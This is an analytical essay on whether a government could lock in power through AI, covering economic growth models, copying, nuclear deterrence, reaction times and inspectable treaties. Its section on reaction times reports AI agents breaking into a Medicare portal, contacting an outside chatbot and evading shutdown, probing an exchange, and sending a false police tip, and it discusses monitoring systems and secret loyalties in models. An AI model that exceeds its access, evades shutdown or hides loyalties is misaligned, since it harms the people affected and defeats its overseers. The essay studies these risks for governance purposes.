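A government that automated its police, payments and factories could still have powerful neighbours. The sixth premise of the argument for fast entrenchment is that nobody could catch up or intervene before that government's lead became decisive. In 2014 Nick Bostrom called a lead big enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. People usually imagine a country gaining this advantage by force, but it might also do so peacefully, by growing until every other economy was tiny compared with its own.

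A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. In Kokotajlo's example, progress runs at 100 times normal speed, so a six-month lead equals fifty years of normal progress, about the time between the biplanes of the First World War and nuclear missiles. The example exaggerates the leader's advantage, because a country has to build the missiles as well as design them, and factories would speed up much less than software.

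### When a bigger economy grows faster

Two countries that both grow by 3% a year stay the same size relative to each other. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could change this. Once robots can build more robots, a country's growth rate could rise as its economy grows, so an early lead would widen. Most economists, however, don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

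In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts with output *Y*₀, its output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where the constant *k* sets the pace. Output becomes infinite when *kY*₀*t* reaches 1, which happens sooner for a larger economy.

Suppose two blocs don't trade with each other and start with outputs of 60 and 40. The table shows their outputs until just before the larger bloc's becomes infinite.

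| Time used, as a share of the larger bloc's time to infinity | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If the larger bloc started out growing by 3% a year, all this would take 33 years, and the last three would matter most.

Real output can't become infinite, because energy and materials are limited and machines take time to build. At some point its doubling time would stop falling. Once both blocs reached the shortest doubling time, *D* years, their shares of output would stop changing. If the smaller bloc followed the same path *L* years behind, the larger bloc would end up 2^(*L*/*D*) times as big.

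For example, a country with an economy 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow by 3% a year. If the doubling time eventually fell to two years, that 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as big as its rival's. If the doubling time fell only to ten years, the leader's economy would be about 2.6 times as big, which is far from dominance.

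### Trade and foreign suppliers

Davidson points out that the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc, because countries that trade can use what the others make. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else kept trading with each other, then under the formula its share would fall to 17% halfway to the others' blow-up and to less than 5% when they were 90% of the way there.

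A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow all the others on its own. A country below half would struggle to reach that share by bargaining, because it would shrink without trade and so has little to threaten the others with.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI might lift the United States above half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If US output grew by a similar factor relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would reach about 70%. The parallel is loose, since Britain started very small and took four centuries. An alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already produce just over half of world output, but it would fall below half if Canada alone left.

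No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy then doubled every year, it would return to its previous output in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

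The losses would probably not be equal. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. A leading country that lost access to both would be short of the chips it needed to stay ahead. Each company could also demand a large share of the profits from AI, since it could wait a few months and deal with the runner-up instead.

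### Copying and theft

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries could copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each new technology, while a follower can buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States while adopting existing technology.

Ideas about AI spread especially easily. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more time to think, and Davidson believes the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. To stop this spread, a government would have to forbid its companies from making profitable sales. Each sale makes the country richer but can also reduce its share of future world output.

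Kokotajlo thinks copying would be too slow to matter, because engineers reverse-engineer products at human speed, however fast those products are designed. Stealing secrets would also become harder, because AI would replace the employees who might leak them or spy for a rival.

But followers would have AI too. Suppose a product takes *C* years to copy today, the leader's progress becomes *m* times as fast, and copying becomes *s* times as fast. By the time followers have copied the product, it will be

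*C* × *m* / *s*

years out of date, measured at today's pace of progress. If *C* is two years and *m* is 100, followers without AI would be 200 years behind. With AI that made them ten times as fast they would be 20 years behind, and with AI as good as the leader's they would be two years behind, as they are now.

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson sees no reason why AI of equal quality should speed up invention more than copying, since copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo expects followers to have worse AI when it matters.

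Davidson's other reason to expect copying is commercial. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies could make a lot of money by having their AI direct German workers in German factories, perhaps to build robots that would then build the next generation of robots there. A ban on such sales would cost American companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

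American companies might still own the German factories and tell their AI not to help anyone copy the robots. But the German government could tax those factories, and its own engineers could study them.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, since it could use obedient AI to block unwanted sales. An alliance of democracies that wanted to leave authoritarian states behind, or a similar alliance led by China, might also make it.

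A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start much smaller. Davidson supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and has nine months before competitors match its AI. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in that time, it would have to double its stock every month. At one doubling a year, it would need nearly nine years. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world, but finds it surprisingly plausible.

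### Why partners might refuse

Members of a winning alliance would have reason to worry that some of their allies would later outgrow them. In Davidson's example, 100 people each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc.

The alliance could still hold together if its members shared an ideology, or if they could use AI to make binding promises not to split. Some might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. The risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

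The promises would have to last, however. If France helped the United States outgrow China and then fell out with the United States ten years later, it would face a much stronger country, without China to turn to.

### Simulating a head start

How often would a head start turn into dominance? Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, simulated a leader and a follower 4,000 times. The model follows the gap between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), in how widely they use it (*z*) and in their hardware. The gaps are in logarithms, so zero means that the two are equal. Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful,

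d*x*/d*t* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

λ₁ is negative if the follower is catching up by copying, but it can be positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. Sytsma always makes λ₂ negative, because followers tend to catch up in using a technology. The leader learns from using its AI, at a rate β, and better AI leads to wider use, at a rate ρ.

The gaps keep growing if λ₁ + λ₂ is positive or if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the gaps close. If β and ρ are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the gaps grow, even though the follower is copying. A lead can therefore become permanent without an intelligence explosion. In the full model, hardware shortages can limit how widely each side uses AI, but a richer leader can afford to build more hardware.

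Sytsma drew most of the simulation's inputs at random from wide ranges and gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years. Over 20 simulated years, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 51% of runs. In another 28%, the gap was growing, but the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average. In the remaining 21%, the two were converging.

A longer head start helped less than one might expect. With a three-month lead, 42% of runs reached the hundredfold gap, and with a two-year lead, 60% did.

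The sign of λ₁ mattered far more. λ₁ was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma drew λ₁ from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it should have been positive in about five-eighths of all runs. That implies that the leader reached the hundredfold gap in roughly 78% of runs with a positive λ₁, but in only 5% or 6% of the others. So the overall figure of 51% mostly reflects how often Sytsma assumed that a lead in AI would be self-reinforcing.

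Each run also holds λ₁ constant for 20 years. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, however, a software explosion stops accelerating after about five months. If the leader's research advantage faded that quickly, far fewer runs would end in dominance.

Even when being ahead helped the leader pull further ahead, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich. The other routes generally took longer.

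Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. The table shows how often the response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

| Follower's response | Runs where λ₁ was positive | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate limits on the leader's chips, supply chains and research | 6% | 68% |
| Strong limits of the same kind | 12% | 93% |
| Strong limits on the use of the leader's AI in other countries | 1% | 19% |

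The last column is based on only about 80 runs. Strong limits on chips and research worked against a self-feeding lead about a quarter of the time if the follower imposed them early, twice as often as if it waited. A country with a fifth of the leader's income probably couldn't restrict the leader's chips unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace.

Sytsma doesn't present any of this as a forecast. The model assumes that AI is reliable and can perfectly replace human workers, and it leaves out war and changing alliances. A country 100 times as rich as a rival might also still be unable to give it orders, especially if the rival has nuclear weapons.

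### Energy and materials in space

A country with 90% of world output might not keep its lead, because it would eventually run out of new technology to discover and the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests it could keep its lead by claiming the resources of the solar system while still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an enormous advantage even after everyone had the same technology.

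It is less clear whether this could also make a country dominant. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if others realised what was at stake and tried to stop it taking more. But if the first country to arrive could keep the others out, it might take nearly everything. A 1967 treaty forbids countries to claim the Moon or the planets, but it would not physically stop them.

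The United States would have a head start in getting to space. The American company SpaceX launched more than four-fifths of the roughly 2,000 tonnes carried into orbit in 2024.

That is still very little for building an economy in space. At the 100 watts per kilogram typical of satellite panels, matching the world's present electricity use would take about 33 million tonnes of solar panels. If launches started at 2,000 tonnes a year and doubled every year, lifting them would take 14 years. Machines that made panels from lunar rock or asteroids could shorten this considerably, because rockets would only have to carry the first machines. Even then, collecting a billion times as much energy as now would take 30 doublings. Space is therefore more likely to make an existing lead permanent than to determine which country gains one in the first few years after AGI.

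### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead over China in AI has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months, according to the German broadcaster DW. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close much of that gap in July, when it beat Anthropic's previous flagship in a popular ranking while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

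The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI models depends on how one measures it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) finds that American models were as good as the Chinese model Kimi K3 about four or five months earlier. The post puts the time Chinese models will need to match the best American one at between 6.6 and 12.5 months, counted from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

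The second gap matters more here. If American AI began improving very quickly, the first gap could still look small, because American models would have passed the Chinese level only recently. scaling01 adds that both figures are probably too low, partly because American companies hold back some of their strongest models.

A gap in test scores can mislead for a similar reason. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, the smallest on record, but 3% might take a month or a year to close.

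China has stayed close to the United States in AI despite having far fewer chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) credits China's policy of open models. Most Chinese developers publish their models, and other people then adapt and improve them. Chinese companies have also learned from American models. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents and other documents, and found that methods of training on those models' output were becoming more sophisticated. Other countries can also use China's open models. If American companies stopped selling their AI in Germany, German engineers could use Chinese models that were less than a year behind.

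Since 19 November, Chinese companies have found it harder to rent chips as well. A new US rule requires licences for large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Chinese developers had used these data centres to get around earlier export controls. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November. American safeguards against distillation have already delayed it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027.

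Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Developers might find ways around the new limits, as they did before. Z.AI says a new design lets its latest model match others about three or four times its size.

Nine months could still understate the American advantage. American companies have far more chips, so they could run many more copies of their software even if both countries' software were equally good.

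### How long a lead would have to last

A nine-month lead in AI gives a country little economic advantage unless the number of factories grows very fast. The table shows how long a leader would need to reach a given share of world output if everyone else's economy stayed the same size. A country with a quarter of world output has to triple its economy to reach half, and multiply it by 27 to reach 90%. An alliance that already has half needs to grow only ninefold to reach 90%.

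| How fast the leader's economy doubles | Country, from a quarter to half | Country, from a quarter to 90% | Alliance, from half to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In four years, then two, then yearly | 5–6 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Every year | 19 months | 4¾ years | 3 years |
| Every three months | 5 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Every month | 7 weeks | 5 months | 3 months |

The first row roughly follows Binder's estimates for the transition to an automated economy, and the second describes that economy once it has the right mix of industries. A country would have to double its economy about every two months, starting on the first day, to go from a quarter to 90% of world output in nine months. That might happen if superintelligent AI invented far better ways of making things, but today's factories couldn't support growth nearly that fast.

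The real times would be longer, because the rest of the world would grow too. Say economies can double in a year at best, and the other countries start along the same path nine months after the leader. If the leader's economy began as large as all of theirs combined, it would end up only about 1.7 times as large. Almost any lead short enough to arise by accident would give a similarly limited advantage.

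At the pace that seems most likely, a country would have to keep its technology from the rest of the world for at least five years, and perhaps ten, to outgrow its rivals. This would take a deliberate effort, because its own companies would want to sell the technology and foreign engineers would want to copy it. An alliance would need somewhat less time, and its members could keep trading with one another. A country that also wanted to outgrow its allies would have to withhold its best AI from them for years, while its companies lost sales and the allies looked for another supplier.

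## Whether rivals and citizens could react in time

A country that needed five or ten years to outgrow its rivals would give them that long to respond. Other steps towards lock-in are much quicker. For example, someone who already controlled an automated police force could change its instructions in an afternoon. The sixth premise holds only if the government moves faster than its opponents react.

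Rivals and citizens need time to notice what is happening, decide what to do and do it. In September 2026, OpenAI took less than three hours to do all three when one of its models got around its restrictions. That summer, the Australian government took twelve weeks just to find out that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites.

### Noticing

On 19 June the agent, whose task was to research medical spending, broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on official emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news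 took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Finding the breach took up to 54 days, reporting it took 29, and passing the report up through the government took nine. Anthropic had a similar delay after one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders in July. The police marked the tip as spam, and later called the two months it took to detect and report the mistake "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

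New laws could shorten reporting delays. California gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But both periods start only when the developer learns of the incident. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August, eight weeks after it happened.

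Automated monitoring can detect problems quickly. On 20 September a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. Outsiders can be fairly quick too. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Transluce announced this within a week. In November, OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Transluce and three other organisations would begin evaluating its models and monitoring systems from the inside.

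All of these were accidents that the companies wanted to find. A minister who changed what the police AI obeyed would want to hide it, and could classify the records. Laws that make companies report accidents would do little to expose the change. Opponents would find it easier to spot physical preparations, since robot factories and power stations are visible from space.

### Deciding and acting

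An OpenAI employee acknowledged the September alert three minutes after it appeared. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a system of the same name that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It says output also stops if the system itself fails.

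OpenAI had already cut the time it needs to decide whether to pause a training run. Under rules reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff have 30 minutes to show that an alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the run, even without proof that anything is wrong.

But Control Room is a way for a developer to stop its own models. Regulators, rivals and voters have no access to it, and if the people running the company were the ones misusing its models, they would not use it.

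Outsiders move far more slowly. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the companies might struggle to agree. Altman's support for a slowdown also helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. In September President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, writes that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown.

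Laws and court cases usually take years. Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. The European Union's AI Act came into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, and the court ordered remedies in September 2025.

Suppose a government's opponents take three months to notice what it is doing, as in the Medicare case, and another year to decide and act, which would be quick for a new law. The table compares this delay with the time each stage of entrenchment might take, counted from the start of that stage.

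| What the government is doing | Rough time needed | Time left after a 15-month reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the instructions of AI that already runs the police | Hours or days | None |
| Automating surveillance and judgement | One year | None |
| Replacing a national police force with robots | Two years | 9 months |
| Replacing the workers who supply food and power | Three years or more | 21 months or more |
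| Outgrowing every rival | Five to ten years | Four to nine years |

The sixth premise is strong for the first two rows and weak for the last two. The quick stages also make a later response harder, because a government that automated its surveillance in the first year could use it in the second to watch people trying to organise.

### What citizens could do, and for how long

Citizens can react within hours under the right conditions. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Members of parliament climbed fences to get past the police, their staff barricaded doors against soldiers, and within three hours parliament voted to end martial law, which was over before dawn. The constitutional court took another four months to remove Yoon from office.

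South Korea's parliament could respond quickly to President Yoon's declaration of martial law in 2024 because he announced it on television, so people knew about it immediately, and the constitution already allowed parliament to end it by majority vote. The soldiers sent to the parliament building also hesitated. Robots guarding the building might have kept the members out, and a president who quietly changed the robots' instructions would not have needed to announce anything.

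Strikes can also work quickly. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and the elected German government fled. Workers began a general strike, many officials refused to follow the new rulers' orders, and the coup collapsed after four days.

Elections come on a fixed schedule, so whether voters can use them to stop entrenchment depends on how long it takes. Americans elect a president every four years. If a plan takes one year and starts at a random time, a presidential election has a one in four chance of falling within it. A two-year plan has an even chance, and would also have to survive a congressional election. A president who chose the starting date could begin just after a presidential election and have almost four years before the next one.

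| Check | How soon it can work | When it loses force |
|---|---|---|
| Staff refuse orders | Hours or days | When machines can do their jobs, perhaps within months for officials but years for police |
| Workers strike | Days or weeks | When robots can supply food and power |
| Courts intervene | Days for a temporary order, years for a full case | When whoever carries out rulings obeys only the ruler |
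| Voters remove the government | Up to four or five years | When the ruler controls the count, the candidates or what voters hear |

Courts could lose the power to enforce their orders early on. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which is under the president. If an AI system that took instructions only from the president's office froze a critic's bank account, a judge's order to unfreeze the account would have no effect. A system trained to obey the courts would instead make judges more powerful than they are now, because no official could ignore their orders.

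Strikes would probably stay effective longer than other forms of resistance, because a government would need millions of robots to replace its essential workers. But strikers need money for food, and a government that controlled payments could cut off their money without affecting anyone else's.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A foreign rival has more ways to respond than a voter, and may not need anyone's permission. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI would have its project sabotaged by rivals, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think this deterrence already exists between AI superpowers, because sabotage is relatively easy.

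*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime that might arise by default. Countries could start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's models, and go as far as destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The threat alone might make governments hold back their own developers.

A rival could carry out sabotage very quickly, since it can prepare its attack years in advance and a missile arrives within an hour. Noticing the threat and deciding to act are harder. Unlike a nuclear attack, a bid for world dominance could look just like a company training its next product. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states can't see their rivals' progress clearly and can't be confident that sabotage would stop it.

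Sabotage may also cause less delay than it seems to. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. A trained AI model is even easier to replace, because its developer can copy its weights to other sites. Rivals would therefore do best to strike before the crucial model existed, but that is when they would have the least evidence that it was dangerous. After that, they could still attack power stations and robot factories, which take years to rebuild.

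Rivals would also have to risk war. If China bombed an American data centre, the United States might retaliate with far more than an attack on a Chinese data centre. An American leader who expected China to back down could carry on regardless.

### Whether AI could undermine nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons let a much poorer country refuse orders from a richer one. To overcome this, the leading country would have to destroy or disable almost all of its rival's weapons, which is a very demanding standard.

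China had about 600 warheads in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If an American first strike destroyed 95% of them and missile defences stopped 90% of the rest, three would still be expected to get through:

600 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 3

For the United States to have a 90% chance of avoiding every warhead, only about one in 5,700 could get through both the strike and the defences, assuming each warhead's chance of getting through is independent of the others'. A ruler who cared little about losing a few cities could accept a higher rate.

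Cyberattacks on a rival's command system are one of the faster ways AI might help an attacker, because they need no new factories. They could become much more powerful within months of a software intelligence explosion. But the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real system, and some arrangements for responding to an attack don't depend on computers. For example, each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister saying what to do if the government has been destroyed.

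Finding submarines would probably take longer. AI could search existing sonar and satellite data in days, but if the data weren't good enough, someone would have to build new sensors and spread them across the oceans. Missile defence needs even more hardware. The United States has only 44 ground-based interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and an attack by China or Russia could involve hundreds of warheads and many decoys.

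A country trying to escape nuclear retaliation would probably need at least several years after AGI, unless it was willing to rely entirely on a cyberattack. Rivals would notice a large building programme and could respond with more missiles or submarines. China roughly doubled its nuclear arsenal between 2020 and 2025. Rivals might also prepare to launch at the first sign of attack, which would make an accidental war more likely.

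Governments have dealt with this problem by agreement before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited the defences that could have undermined deterrence. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

The deterrence that protects countries from one another doesn't protect citizens from their own government. If a nuclear power locked in a dictatorship within its borders, its weapons would also discourage outsiders from intervening.

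### What defenders gain from AI

One counterargument is that AI would speed up the response as well as the threat. OpenAI's record supports this. The company took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, but 15 minutes to detect the escape in September. A system that read every tip as it arrived could also have saved the Australian agency a day and a half.

AI would do less to speed up decisions that people have to make together. In the earlier example, reducing the time to notice from three months to a day would only cut the whole reaction from 15 months to 12. AI could draft a law in minutes and explain it to every member of parliament, but a majority would still have to vote for it.

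Legislators could save most of that time by deciding in advance, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule. For example, a law could make the government's authority over police AI expire every 30 days unless parliament renewed it. A government that stalled would then lose that authority. The drawback is that a country can't keep switching off its police, whereas a company can restart a training run after a false alarm. The rule would also have to be built into the AI before the government depended on the system.

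Citizens and rivals would need access to good AI too. If the government controlled the data centres, it could cut off everyone else's access. This gives citizens and rivals another reason to act early, as the follower had in Sytsma's simulations.

### Deals before anyone knows who will win

Rivals could also agree, before either wins, to share power. Forethought's article on grand deals compares this with insuring a house. The owner and the insurer can both gain from a policy before they know whether lightning will strike, but not after it has struck. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed share of future power to a gamble on getting all of it or none.

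A simple model shows how much they could gain. Suppose each government values a share *s* of world power at √*s*, so a quarter of the world is worth half as much to it as the whole. If the leader has a probability *p* of winning everything, it will accept any guaranteed share above *p*². Its rival will accept any share above (1 − *p*)². What remains for them to bargain over is

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

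| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

A deal becomes less valuable as the winner becomes clearer. If the two sides have equal chances of winning today and the odds will be 70 to 30 next year, waiting a year reduces the gain from 50% to 42%, whichever side pulls ahead. The rival has the most reason to hurry, because it could hope for half the world at the start but hardly any of it by the end.

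Overconfidence can prevent a deal at any stage. If both governments think they have an 80% chance of winning, each demands a share of at least 64%, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. Trump said in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot". A government that values only total victory will also refuse a deal, however unsure it is of winning.

The winner might not keep its promise either. A comment published with Forethought's article points out that powerful parties have often broken deals once they no longer needed them. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but seized Crimea twenty years later.

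### Treaties that both sides can inspect

AI might make such promises binding through the kind of treaty MacAskill describes, one that neither government could order its forces to break. He says in his Forethought essay that both countries might want such a treaty to avoid the losses of war and economic conflict, and that it should be possible in principle once people understand neural networks well enough. He doesn't estimate when that would be.

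Each country would have to know how many machines the other had, confirm that those machines ran the agreed software, and understand the software well enough to trust it. It would also have to keep checking, because a software update could invalidate the earlier checks.

Checking the software is the easiest part of an inspection. Inspectors can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if even one weight does. Suppose a country has a million police and military robots and has secretly altered 1,000 of them. If inspectors could read the fingerprints reliably, checking 3,000 robots at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one altered machine. But random checks can't find robots missing from the list that inspectors sample from. To find those, inspectors would have to track chips, gears and electricity, and look for hidden factories.

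Trusting the software is the hardest part. Each government would worry that the other's engineers had built a secret loyalty into the model, and current methods can't rule that out. Each government would also hesitate to let foreign inspectors study its best military AI closely enough to steal it. The two countries might avoid both problems by building one enforcement model together, though they would still have to be sure it would keep its goal.

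Arms control gives some idea of the time needed. American and Russian negotiators took about a year to agree on the New START treaty, which came into force in 2011 and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but they had decades of experience to draw on. START I, the first treaty to cut the two sides' long-range arsenals, took nine years from the first talks to signature. If both governments were eager, agreeing on rules for how to count machines and match software might therefore take one to three years. Learning to trust the software might take much longer. AI could speed up the research, but each government would still have to agree to open its bases.

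A treaty begun after AGI could easily come too late to protect the weaker side. The two governments could start work on inspections now, before anyone has finished the AI that would enforce the treaty. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Those approaches would need some of the same measurements as the inspections.

A successful treaty could also lock in a division of power. If the United States and China split future power between them and built AI to enforce the split, neither could dominate the other, but the roughly four-fifths of the world's people who live in other countries would have had no say. MacAskill adds that if defence became much easier than attack, especially in space, the first division of resources could last indefinitely.

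Forethought's article suggests limits on early deals. The parties would have to show that they understood the terms, they could stake only part of their future resources, and deals that were clearly mistaken when made could be cancelled. An expiry date would leave later generations more freedom, but it would also give the weaker country less protection. If a treaty expired after ten years and the leader had become far stronger, the weaker country would have to negotiate again with almost nothing to offer.
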